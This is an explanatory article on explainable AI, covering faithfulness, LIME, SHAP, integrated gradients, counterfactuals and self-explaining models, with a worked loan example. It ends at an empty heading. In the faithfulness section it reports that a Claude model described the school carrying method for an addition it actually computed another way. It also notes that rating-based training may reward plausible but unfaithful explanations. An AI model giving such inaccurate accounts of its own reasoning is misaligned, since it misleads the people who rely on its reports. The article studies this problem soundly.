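# Explainable AI: how a machine learning model can account for its decisions and mistakes

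## What it means for a model to explain a decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of methods that let people learn why a machine learning model produced a given output. A machine learning model is a program that learned from examples, rather than from a programmer's step-by-step instructions, how to turn an input (a loan application, an X-ray, a typed question) into an output (a score, a diagnosis, a paragraph of text). People ask for explanations most urgently when an output was wrong or did harm, because someone then has to find out what happened and whether it will happen again. Many researchers call the same work "interpretability". In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain that the field has never agreed on how the two terms differ or whom the explanations are for.

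### What "why?" can ask for

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why. The applicant might want to know which facts in the application counted against it, what would have changed the result (such as a smaller loan or another year in the same job), or what rule the bank follows. Or the applicant might doubt that the decision was justified, either because the prediction looks mistaken or because the bank should not have used some of the facts. An answer to one of these questions need not answer the others. Learning that existing debts weighed heavily does not tell the applicant how much debt to pay off, and a decision that follows the bank's rule can still be unjustified if the rule is bad.

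Research on explanation outside computing can help sort out such questions. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper that urges computer scientists to read this work, most philosophers and psychologists who study explanation hold that a why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what the asker expected. The asker often leaves Q unstated. The applicant may mean "why refuse me rather than approve me?" or "why refuse me when you approved a colleague on the same salary?", and these call for different answers. The contrast also makes the question easier to answer, because the explainer only has to find the difference between the two cases and can leave out other causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that some theorists disagree. They think people also ask why about plain facts, out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions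 only about events that surprised them, but on either view an unexpected refusal calls for a contrastive explanation.

Explaining one decision also differs from explaining a whole model. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective contractors of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, listed the questions a user has about an AI system. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern a single output, while "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" concern the model in general. An explanation of one refusal could be correct without showing whether the model treats self-employed people worse than others. Conversely, existing debt might matter most across all the bank's customers, while this applicant was refused because of a missed payment.

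### How a trained model reaches an output

The application enters the model as a list of numbers for income, debts and years in the current job. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent AI, multiplies these numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, puts each sum through a simple function and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces a single number, which the bank treats as the chance that the borrower will default and compares with a cut-off. The weights start out random. During training, software runs past loans through the network, compares each output with whether the borrower defaulted, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking.

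Language models work on the same principle. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, describes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) how Claude turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then turns numbers back into words.

Nobody writes down a rule for refusing loans or choosing words at any point in this process. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says of the company's own systems that it designs the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and that the result is a web of connections no human can easily decipher. The makers can print every weight and every intermediate sum, but they cannot translate those numbers into reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasts this with ordinary software, which does a thing because a person programmed it to. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*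 (2025) that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it picks certain words, or why it occasionally makes a mistake despite usually being accurate.

A *black-box model* is one whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Whether a model counts as a black box depends partly on who is looking. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a model may be opaque to its developers, to experts in its subject, or to the general public, and that making it clear to one group does not make it clear to the others.

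A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method that someone applies to a trained model without changing it. A *self-explaining model* computes its answer from quantities that are themselves the explanation. A familiar example is a scorecard that adds or subtracts points for each fact about a borrower, since the points both determine the score and explain it. A *self-explanation* is an account in words that a language model gives of its own output. A language model that gives self-explanations is still a black box rather than a self-explaining model, because the computation that produced the explanation need not be the one that produced the answer.

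### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A *faithful* explanation accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, while a *plausible* one is convincing to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, so one that convinces every reader may still not match the model.

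Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the answer while a parallel path computed the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. That explanation was clear and described a valid way to add, but the researchers found a different process in the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. This evidence is limited because the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

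A reader could not have told from the carried 1 that the explanation was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people generally cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not have needed the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the reasons, and believes that the account reflects how the model works. If the account is false, the judge may be worse off than with no account.

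Some methods almost always produce plausible explanations but do nothing to make them faithful. For example, if a developer trains a text generator on explanations written by people and attaches it to a model, the generator will learn to sound like people explaining themselves. Developers also train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that this creates a similar pressure, because raters reward explanations that sound good. The paper notes that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness with which to settle the question.

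Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as another quality to measure alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is useful if it helps someone reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It "explains" each answer by highlighting parts of the input, choosing random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People soon learn to trust the answers with the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although every highlight misreports what the model relied on. A trial in which explanations improved people's decisions therefore does not establish that the explanations were faithful.

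Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation matching a black-box model in every respect would be the model itself, and that people who could follow it would have no black box to explain. They conclude that a post-hoc explanation is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg start from much the same premise, that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, and they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". But they conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and inputs. Their conclusion is more workable, because an account of a refused loan that omits a dozen minor influences can still be right about the major one, which is enough for many purposes.

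Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the decision was right. If a clerk drops a zero from the applicant's income, a faithful explanation of the refusal is that the income was too low, even though the refusal is a mistake. The explanation helps only because someone can compare the stated reason with the payslip. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg object to grading explanations against the reasons people would give for the correct answer. A method that gave plausible reasons for every output would score well on such a test even when the model had relied on something absurd.

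### From MYCIN to the DARPA programme

Computer programs once produced faithful explanations easily. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections, used rules its builders had taken from medical experts and written by hand. Its explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the rule the program was using, first in programming code and later in English. Randall Davis turned this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

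In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a session that shows the commands in use. When MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY. The program displays a message that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists what it has already established about the organism (its staining, shape and relation to oxygen) and displays the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor can type HOW to trace any of the listed facts to its origin. One came from another rule, and another from an answer the doctor had typed a few questions earlier.

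MYCIN could do all this because it kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including why a rule failed. Its explanations translated that record, so they were faithful by construction, but they could not show whether a rule was a good one. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The program could cite the rule but did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Similarly, the applicant who hears only which rule the bank applied cannot tell whether the refusal was justified.

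Hand-written rules lost ground for reasons that had little to do with explanation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that systems built on these rules proved too brittle for the complexity of the real world, and that even their traces of reasoning didn't give users what they needed to understand them. Models that learn from data performed far better, but they had no list of human-written rules to print.

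DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, started work in May 2017, and funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, the agency defines explainable AI systems as ones that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The teams could alter neural networks to learn more understandable features, build models with an interpretable structure, or experiment on a black box and infer an approximate model of it. Such research predated the programme, but Afroogh and colleagues credit DARPA with making it a formal field. They say the field then put most of its effort into post-hoc methods and treated self-explaining models as an afterthought.

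Gunning proposed to judge the programme's success by measuring whether users were satisfied, understood the system, performed their tasks better and trusted the system appropriately. Finding and correcting the system's errors came last, as "extra credit". The plan had no separate heading for faithfulness, though one planned test, of whether users could predict what the system would do next, comes close to measuring it.

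### Who asks, and five views of how to answer

DARPA had in mind people who depend on a system's output to do their jobs, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pursue. Doctors were in that position with MYCIN. The project's researchers surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a computer consultant. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* adds that a doctor bears moral and legal responsibility for acting on the advice.

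In the loan case, though, the user in DARPA's sense is the bank's loan officer. The applicant doesn't use the model, and wants either to contest the decision or to learn what to change before applying again. The model's developers want to find and fix faults, which was Shortliffe's original motive. Regulators want to hold the bank to account, and in some places the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Amodei mentions mortgage assessment as a business where lenders cannot legally use opaque models for this reason.

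These audiences need different things from an explanation. The MYCIN team built explanations partly to persuade and to gain acceptance, and a plausible explanation can gain acceptance whether or not it is faithful. But for a developer looking for a fault or a regulator looking for discrimination, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because it directs them to the wrong place.

Researchers hold five broad views about how to meet these demands. Some take a finished model and trace each prediction back to the inputs that contributed to it. Others want to replace black-box models with self-explaining ones for important decisions. A third group asks a language model to explain its answer, and also looks for the explanation in any reasoning the model writes before answering. A fourth group distrusts those accounts and looks for the explanation in the network's internal activations. Finally,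 Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the system on that record, without any claim about why it made those predictions.

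## Tracing a finished model's prediction back to its inputs

The best-known post-hoc methods compute how much each input contributed to one prediction. An *input attribution* (often called a "feature attribution") assigns each input a number, positive if the input raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. For a refused loan, the attributions might be −27.5 percentage points for a missed payment and −5 for a short address history. Related methods look for the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

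### The case for leaving the model alone

Supporters of these methods want to explain the models that organisations already use. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that the most accurate models for large datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret. They write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a second, simpler model to explain it. Building the second model doesn't change the first, so the organisation loses no accuracy and doesn't have to retrain anything.

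Changing an image recognition network to make it explainable can make it less accurate. Class activation mapping, an earlier technique, shows which regions of a picture supported a network's label, but for many networks developers first had to replace some layers and retrain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that this raised the share of pictures one standard network misclassified from 30.4% to 33.4%. Their own method works on the unmodified network, so the error rate stays at 30.4%.

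Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, want an explainer to treat every model as a black box. The same explainer then works on any model, including types not yet invented, and a developer can use it to compare rival models. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, add a commercial reason. A company may refuse to reveal how its model works, to protect trade secrets or to stop customers from gaming the system, but it can still tell a customer which different facts would have changed the decision.

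Supporters can also answer Afroogh and colleagues' objection that a post-hoc explanation never fully matches the model. Ribeiro and colleagues aim only for "local fidelity", meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained.

### A refused loan in eight runs

Suppose the bank's model gives a typical applicant a 70% chance of approval and a refused applicant 20%. The typical applicant is the *baseline*, the reference input against which a method measures contributions. The two applications differ in three facts: the refused applicant has a missed payment (A), a low income (B) and a short address history (C). An analyst can run the model on every mixture of the two applications.

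| Facts changed from the baseline to the applicant's values | Approval chance |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 70% |
| A, missed payment | 50% |
| B, low income | 60% |
| C, short address history | 65% |
| A and B | 25% |
| A and C | 45% |
| B and C | 55% |
| A, B and C (the applicant) | 20% |

The short address history lowers the score by 5 points whatever the other facts are. The effects of the other two facts are harder to separate. The missed payment alone lowers the score by 20 points and the low income alone by 10, but together they lower it by 45. If the analyst changes the payment record first, the missed payment seems to account for 20 points, but if the analyst changes it after the income, it seems to account for 35. Attribution methods differ in how they turn such a table into one number per fact, and in how they avoid filling in the whole table, which has eight rows for three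 facts but more than a million for twenty.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It fits a simple model, called a *surrogate model*, to imitate a complex model's behaviour near a single input.

The analyst first describes the input as a list of parts that people can recognise and that software can switch on or off. For a text these are the words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model itself may represent the text or photograph quite differently. The software then makes thousands of altered copies with random parts switched off, runs the model on each copy and records the outputs. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model, which simply adds up one number for each part that is present, and limits how many parts may have a number.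 Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black-box model, $x$ is the input, and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates the mismatch is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

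Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists the parts still switched on in it, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies differ more from the original. The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than $K$ parts. Solving this exactly would take too long, so LIME first picks $K$ parts with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those parts by least squares.

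The choice of $\sigma$ can change the explanation. In the loan example, if $\sigma$ is so large that all eight rows count equally, the fitted contributions are −27.5 for the missed payment, −17.5 for the income and −5 for the address history. If $\sigma$ is so small that only the applicant's own row and the three rows one change away count, the contributions are −35, −25 and −5. The second set correctly describes what any single change would do for this applicant, but it adds up to −65, and the applicant is only 50 points below the baseline. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, and argue that this is why its contributions can fail to add up.

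LIME has nevertheless exposed serious faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages they held back for testing. The explanations gave high weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and are unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages on the same subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such words by hand, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69%), so a developer who compared only the test scores would have chosen the version that did worse on the web pages.

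In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The result is encouraging, but anyone can recognise this fault once it is highlighted, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler ones. It also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

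LIME cannot explain some behaviour because of the parts the analyst chose. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", switching patches on and off cannot reveal this, since the sepia tone covers the whole picture. A linear surrogate also fits poorly where the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

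### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theorists have long studied how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The *Shapley value* pays each player the average of what that player adds, taken over every order in which the players could join. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the inputs as players and the change in the model's output as the payoff. The contribution of input $i$ is

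$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The quantity $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others keep their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

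Three facts can change in six orders. The following table shows how many points each fact costs at the moment it changes.

| Order of changes | A, missed payment | B, low income | C, short address history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −20 | −25 | −5 |
| A, C, B | −20 | −25 | −5 |
| B, A, C | −35 | −10 | −5 |
| B, C, A | −35 | −10 | −5 |
| C, A, B | −20 | −25 | −5 |
| C, B, A | −35 | −10 | −5 |
| **Average** | **−27.5** | **−17.5** | **−5** |

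The averages add up to −50 points, the exact difference between the applicant's 20% and the baseline's 70%. Together, the missed payment and the low income lower the prediction by 15 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits those 15 points equally between them.

The main argument for this division is that it is the only one that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, lists the usual four. *Efficiency* requires the contributions to add up to the whole change in output. *Symmetry* requires two inputs to have equal contributions if they make the same difference when added to any combination of the other inputs. *Linearity* requires that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its contributions are the sums of theirs. The *dummy* condition requires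 an input that never changes the output to have a contribution of zero.

Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, one per input. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy a slightly different list of three conditions, so any other method of this kind must violate at least one. *Local accuracy* corresponds to efficiency. *Missingness* requires that an absent input contribute nothing. *Consistency* requires that an input's contribution not fall when the model changes so that the input's effect grows or stays the same in every combination.

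This theorem determines how to divide the total once $v$ is known for every combination, but an analyst still has to decide what an "absent" input means. The loan example replaces absent facts with those of a typical applicant. Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with someone who also missed a payment but is otherwise typical, and so has a 50% chance. The missed payment then contributes nothing, the low income contributes −25 and the address history −5. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions because the baseline is the Q in "Why P rather than Q?" An applicant who asks why a colleague with the same payment record got a loan needs the second result.

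Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) defines $v(S)$ as the model's average output when only the facts in $S$ are known, instead of using a single baseline. The average weights possible values of the missing facts by how likely they are given the known ones. This is hard to compute, so practical versions often assume that the inputs are independent and fill the gaps with values from other customers. The model may then have to score people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists the choice of baseline and of how to remove inputs as an unsolved difficulty for SHAP.

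Lundberg and Lee also found a quicker way to estimate the values. *Kernel SHAP* fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs, as LIME does, but replaces the rule-of-thumb weights with

$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

where $M$ is the number of inputs and $s$ is how many of them are present. The weight is infinite when no inputs or all inputs are present, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant. With these weights, and with every combination in the table, the regression returns the Shapley values. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input and for 100 inputs exceeds $10^{30}$, so analysts fit the regression to a sample and accept some error.

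### Integrated gradients

Developers with access to a neural network's weights can avoid most of these runs by using *gradients*. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Software computes the gradients for all inputs at once by working backwards through the network, much as it does in training. Multiplying each input by its gradient is a natural way to calculate its contribution, because in a linear model this gives exactly the amount that the input adds to the total.

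Gradients can mislead in a nonlinear network. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. They therefore require *sensitivity*, which means that if an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get some credit. They also require *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same attributions, even if they are built differently.

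Their method, *integrated gradients*, satisfies both. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The contributions have a property called *completeness*, which is the same idea as efficiency:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

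For example, suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, so $F(x,y)=xy$. Between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3), the output rises from 0 to 6. Points on the straight line between them have the form $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x$ equals $y$, which is $3\alpha$ and averages 1.5 along the line. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a contribution of 3. The gradient for $y$ equals $x$, which is $2\alpha$ and averages 1, and multiplying by 3 gives $y$ a contribution of 3 as well. The contributions add up to 6, which matches the change in output. Gradient times input uses only the gradients at the endpoint, which are 3 for $x$ and 2 for $y$. It gives 3 × 2 = 6 to $x$ and 2 × 3 = 6 to $y$, a total of 12, twice the actual change.

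In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and developers can use completeness to check whether they used enough. When the researchers applied the method to a network that predicts how molecules behave, it gave identical contributions to atoms that had different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms and their neighbours. They also found that a network that classified questions by the type of answer needed was using the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

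Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both satisfy their conditions. Consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because the first is the smaller at every point on the line. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because neither can raise the output on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but researchers continue to try others, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes one.

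The choice of baseline also affects the result. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, which contains no objects. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to a black cat the network correctly identified.

### Grad-CAM heatmaps

For photographs, people usually want to see a region rather than thousands of separate pixel scores. Grad-CAM highlights such regions for convolutional networks, a common type of image model whose layers contain many small grids called feature maps. Each map records where in the picture some pattern occurs. To explain the label "cat", Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the cat score with respect to every cell of every map in the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight, then multiplies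 each map by its weight and adds the results. It discards negative values, since those regions probably support other labels, and stretches the result over the photograph as a heatmap.

In a picture of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" covers the cat and the one for "dog" covers the dog. Each heatmap takes one run of the network and part of a backward pass, which is much less computation than covering one patch at a time and measuring how the score changes. The heatmaps are coarse because the grid was only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. They show where the evidence is, but not whether the network responded to the ears, the stripes or the cushion underneath.

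### Counterfactual explanations

None of these numbers tells the applicant directly how to get the loan. Wachter and colleagues propose to give people a statement of this form: the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of an input that shows whether the output changes too. Wachter and colleagues look for the closest one that produces the desired output. If $x$ is the original input and $y'$ is the output the person wants, they look for

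$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises a counterfactual $x'$ whose output misses the target, and the second penalises its distance from the original. The software repeatedly increases $\lambda$, which raises the penalty for missing the target, until the output is close enough. For the distance $d$, Wachter and colleagues add up the changes in the inputs, each divided by how much people in the data typically differ on that input. This distance stops the search from treating one pound of income as equal to one missed payment, and favours counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

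Suppose the bank approves anyone whose chance is above 50%. Removing the missed payment would raise the applicant's chance from 20% to 55%, which is enough for approval. A normal income would raise it only to 45%, a longer address history only to 25%, and both together to exactly 50%, which is still not enough. The yes-or-no decision therefore depended only on the missed payment, although the low income accounts for 17.5 of the 50 points in the Shapley division of the score. An applicant who saw only the contributions might reasonably find a better-paid job and apply again, but the bank would still reject the application.

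If the applicant never missed a payment, the counterfactual identifies the record to dispute. But if the record is correct, the applicant can't undo the missed payment. The closest counterfactual can therefore help someone understand or contest a decision and still be useless as advice. To give advice, the search has to hold fixed whatever the person can't change and vary only the other inputs, such as the size of the loan.

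A change must also be possible given the person's other circumstances. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a higher income that would require a different career, so income and career should change together. Their own search treats inputs as independent, which they argue is adequate for finding errors in a person's data. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because the smallest change is often not the easiest to make.

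The researchers trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They then searched for the changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With a simple distance measure, the search returned fractional values for race, and when they restricted race to the two recorded categories, it returned impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the better distance measure, the grades became sensible, but each black student in the published examples received a counterfactual with a slightly different exam score and a different race. This is absurd as advice, but it is clear evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only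 some of the facts that a decision depended on.

For photographs, the closest counterfactual often changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, yet the network gives it a completely different label. Security researchers use the same kind of search to fool networks. The altered picture is very close to the original but unlike any real photograph, so Wachter and colleagues advise against relying on counterfactuals for images until researchers can describe what real images have in common.

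### Scaling to language models

A loan application might contain twenty facts, but a prompt to a language model can contain thousands of words. The output is also text, and an attribution method needs a number. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) take a common approach. They keep the model's original answer, hide some words of the prompt, and measure the probability the model now assigns to that answer. If hiding a word makes the answer much less probable, the word supported it. Hiding whole sentences or documents instead reduces the number of inputs and can show which source an answer drew on.

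Each altered prompt is another query to the model. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a LIME explanation takes about 1,000 queries. Explaining 50 answers from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. This is affordable for a lawsuit over one decision, but not for a service that gives millions of answers a day.

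Liu and colleagues reduce the cost of explaining a large language model by explaining a cheaper, smaller one instead. Language models often respond alike to similar prompts, so a small model's explanation may fit a large one. The researchers first test on a sample whether the small model's explanations predict the large model's behaviour at least 90% as well as the large model's own explanations. For each new prompt, they then check that both models give the same answer. Across 12 models, the cheaper explanations kept more than 90% of the fidelity at about 11% of the cost, although the first test's 90% threshold partly accounts for that fidelity. The second check is a problem for anyone investigating errors, because the method provides no explanation when the large model makes a mistake that the small one doesn't.

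A second line of work reduces the number of queries to the original model. As *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes, estimators of Shapley values now commonly make a fixed number of queries, fit a surrogate that imitates the model, and report the surrogate's Shapley values, which are easy to calculate. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) points out that if the surrogate is too simple, the estimates can stay wrong however many queries the analyst makes. One remedy is to estimate the surrogate's error and correct for it. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, do this with decision-tree surrogates and work out when the correction helps without adding too much random error.

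Language also makes it harder to give each input a single number. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although neither is positive by itself. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find such combinations. In the loan example, it would list the extra 15 points lost when the missed payment and the low income occur together as a separate item. Earlier methods examined every possible combination and became impractical at around 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 because only a few combinations usually matter, and because it chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal. It still needs about 20,000 queries for a prompt with 100 parts.

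Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold. They noticed that when a group of words matters together, smaller groups within it usually matter as well. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so they fitted a series of small trees to the model's outputs and extracted the important combinations from them. Around 2,000 queries per explanation is still a lot for a large commercial model. The largest language models in their tests had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

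Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so a word in the prompt may affect the answer indirectly, by influencing an early step of the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) argues that methods which measure only the prompt's direct effect on the answer assign credit to the wrong words. It proposes adding up the influence along every route through the generated text.

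*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the reasoning and the answer as one fixed response. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with the chosen words blanked out, and measures how much less probable the whole response becomes. A single backward pass then divides this difference among the words. DeltaTrace uses only the baseline and the input, instead of sampling many points between them as integrated gradients does. At each step of the computation, it divides the change in output among the changes in input, and when two changing quantities are multiplied, it splits their joint effect equally. For $F=xy$ this again gives 3 and 3. The contributions add up to the measured difference, so an analyst can total them for a sentence or a passage. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, explaining 16 examples took 11.4 seconds in total.

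Two runs and a backward pass take far less computation than thousands of queries, and other gradient-based methods are also fast. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports 1,230 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Splitting each prompt into overlapping sections reduces the time to 690 seconds but makes the explanations slightly less faithful. These methods all need the model's weights and activations. Companies that run closed models could use these methods to offer explanations with their answers, but a bank that rents such a model has to pay for the queries or rely on a cheaper stand-in.

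## Building models that are self-explaining

Methods that trace a prediction to its inputs keep the black box model and compute an explanation afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this when a mistake can harm someone's health or take away their freedom. Like Afroogh and colleagues, Rudin holds that a separate explanation can never match the black box completely. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a judge or doctor can't tell which cases those are. Rudin wants organisations to use models whose computation people can follow.

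Even a surrogate that reproduces a model's outputs may compute them differently. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had its own weight, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation could give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, but outsiders could settle that question far more easily if they could read the formula.

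COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (With 130 entries and independent errors, it would be 73%.) The score does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but a judge who cannot see the formula may not know the score leaves it out.

### Rule lists and scoring systems

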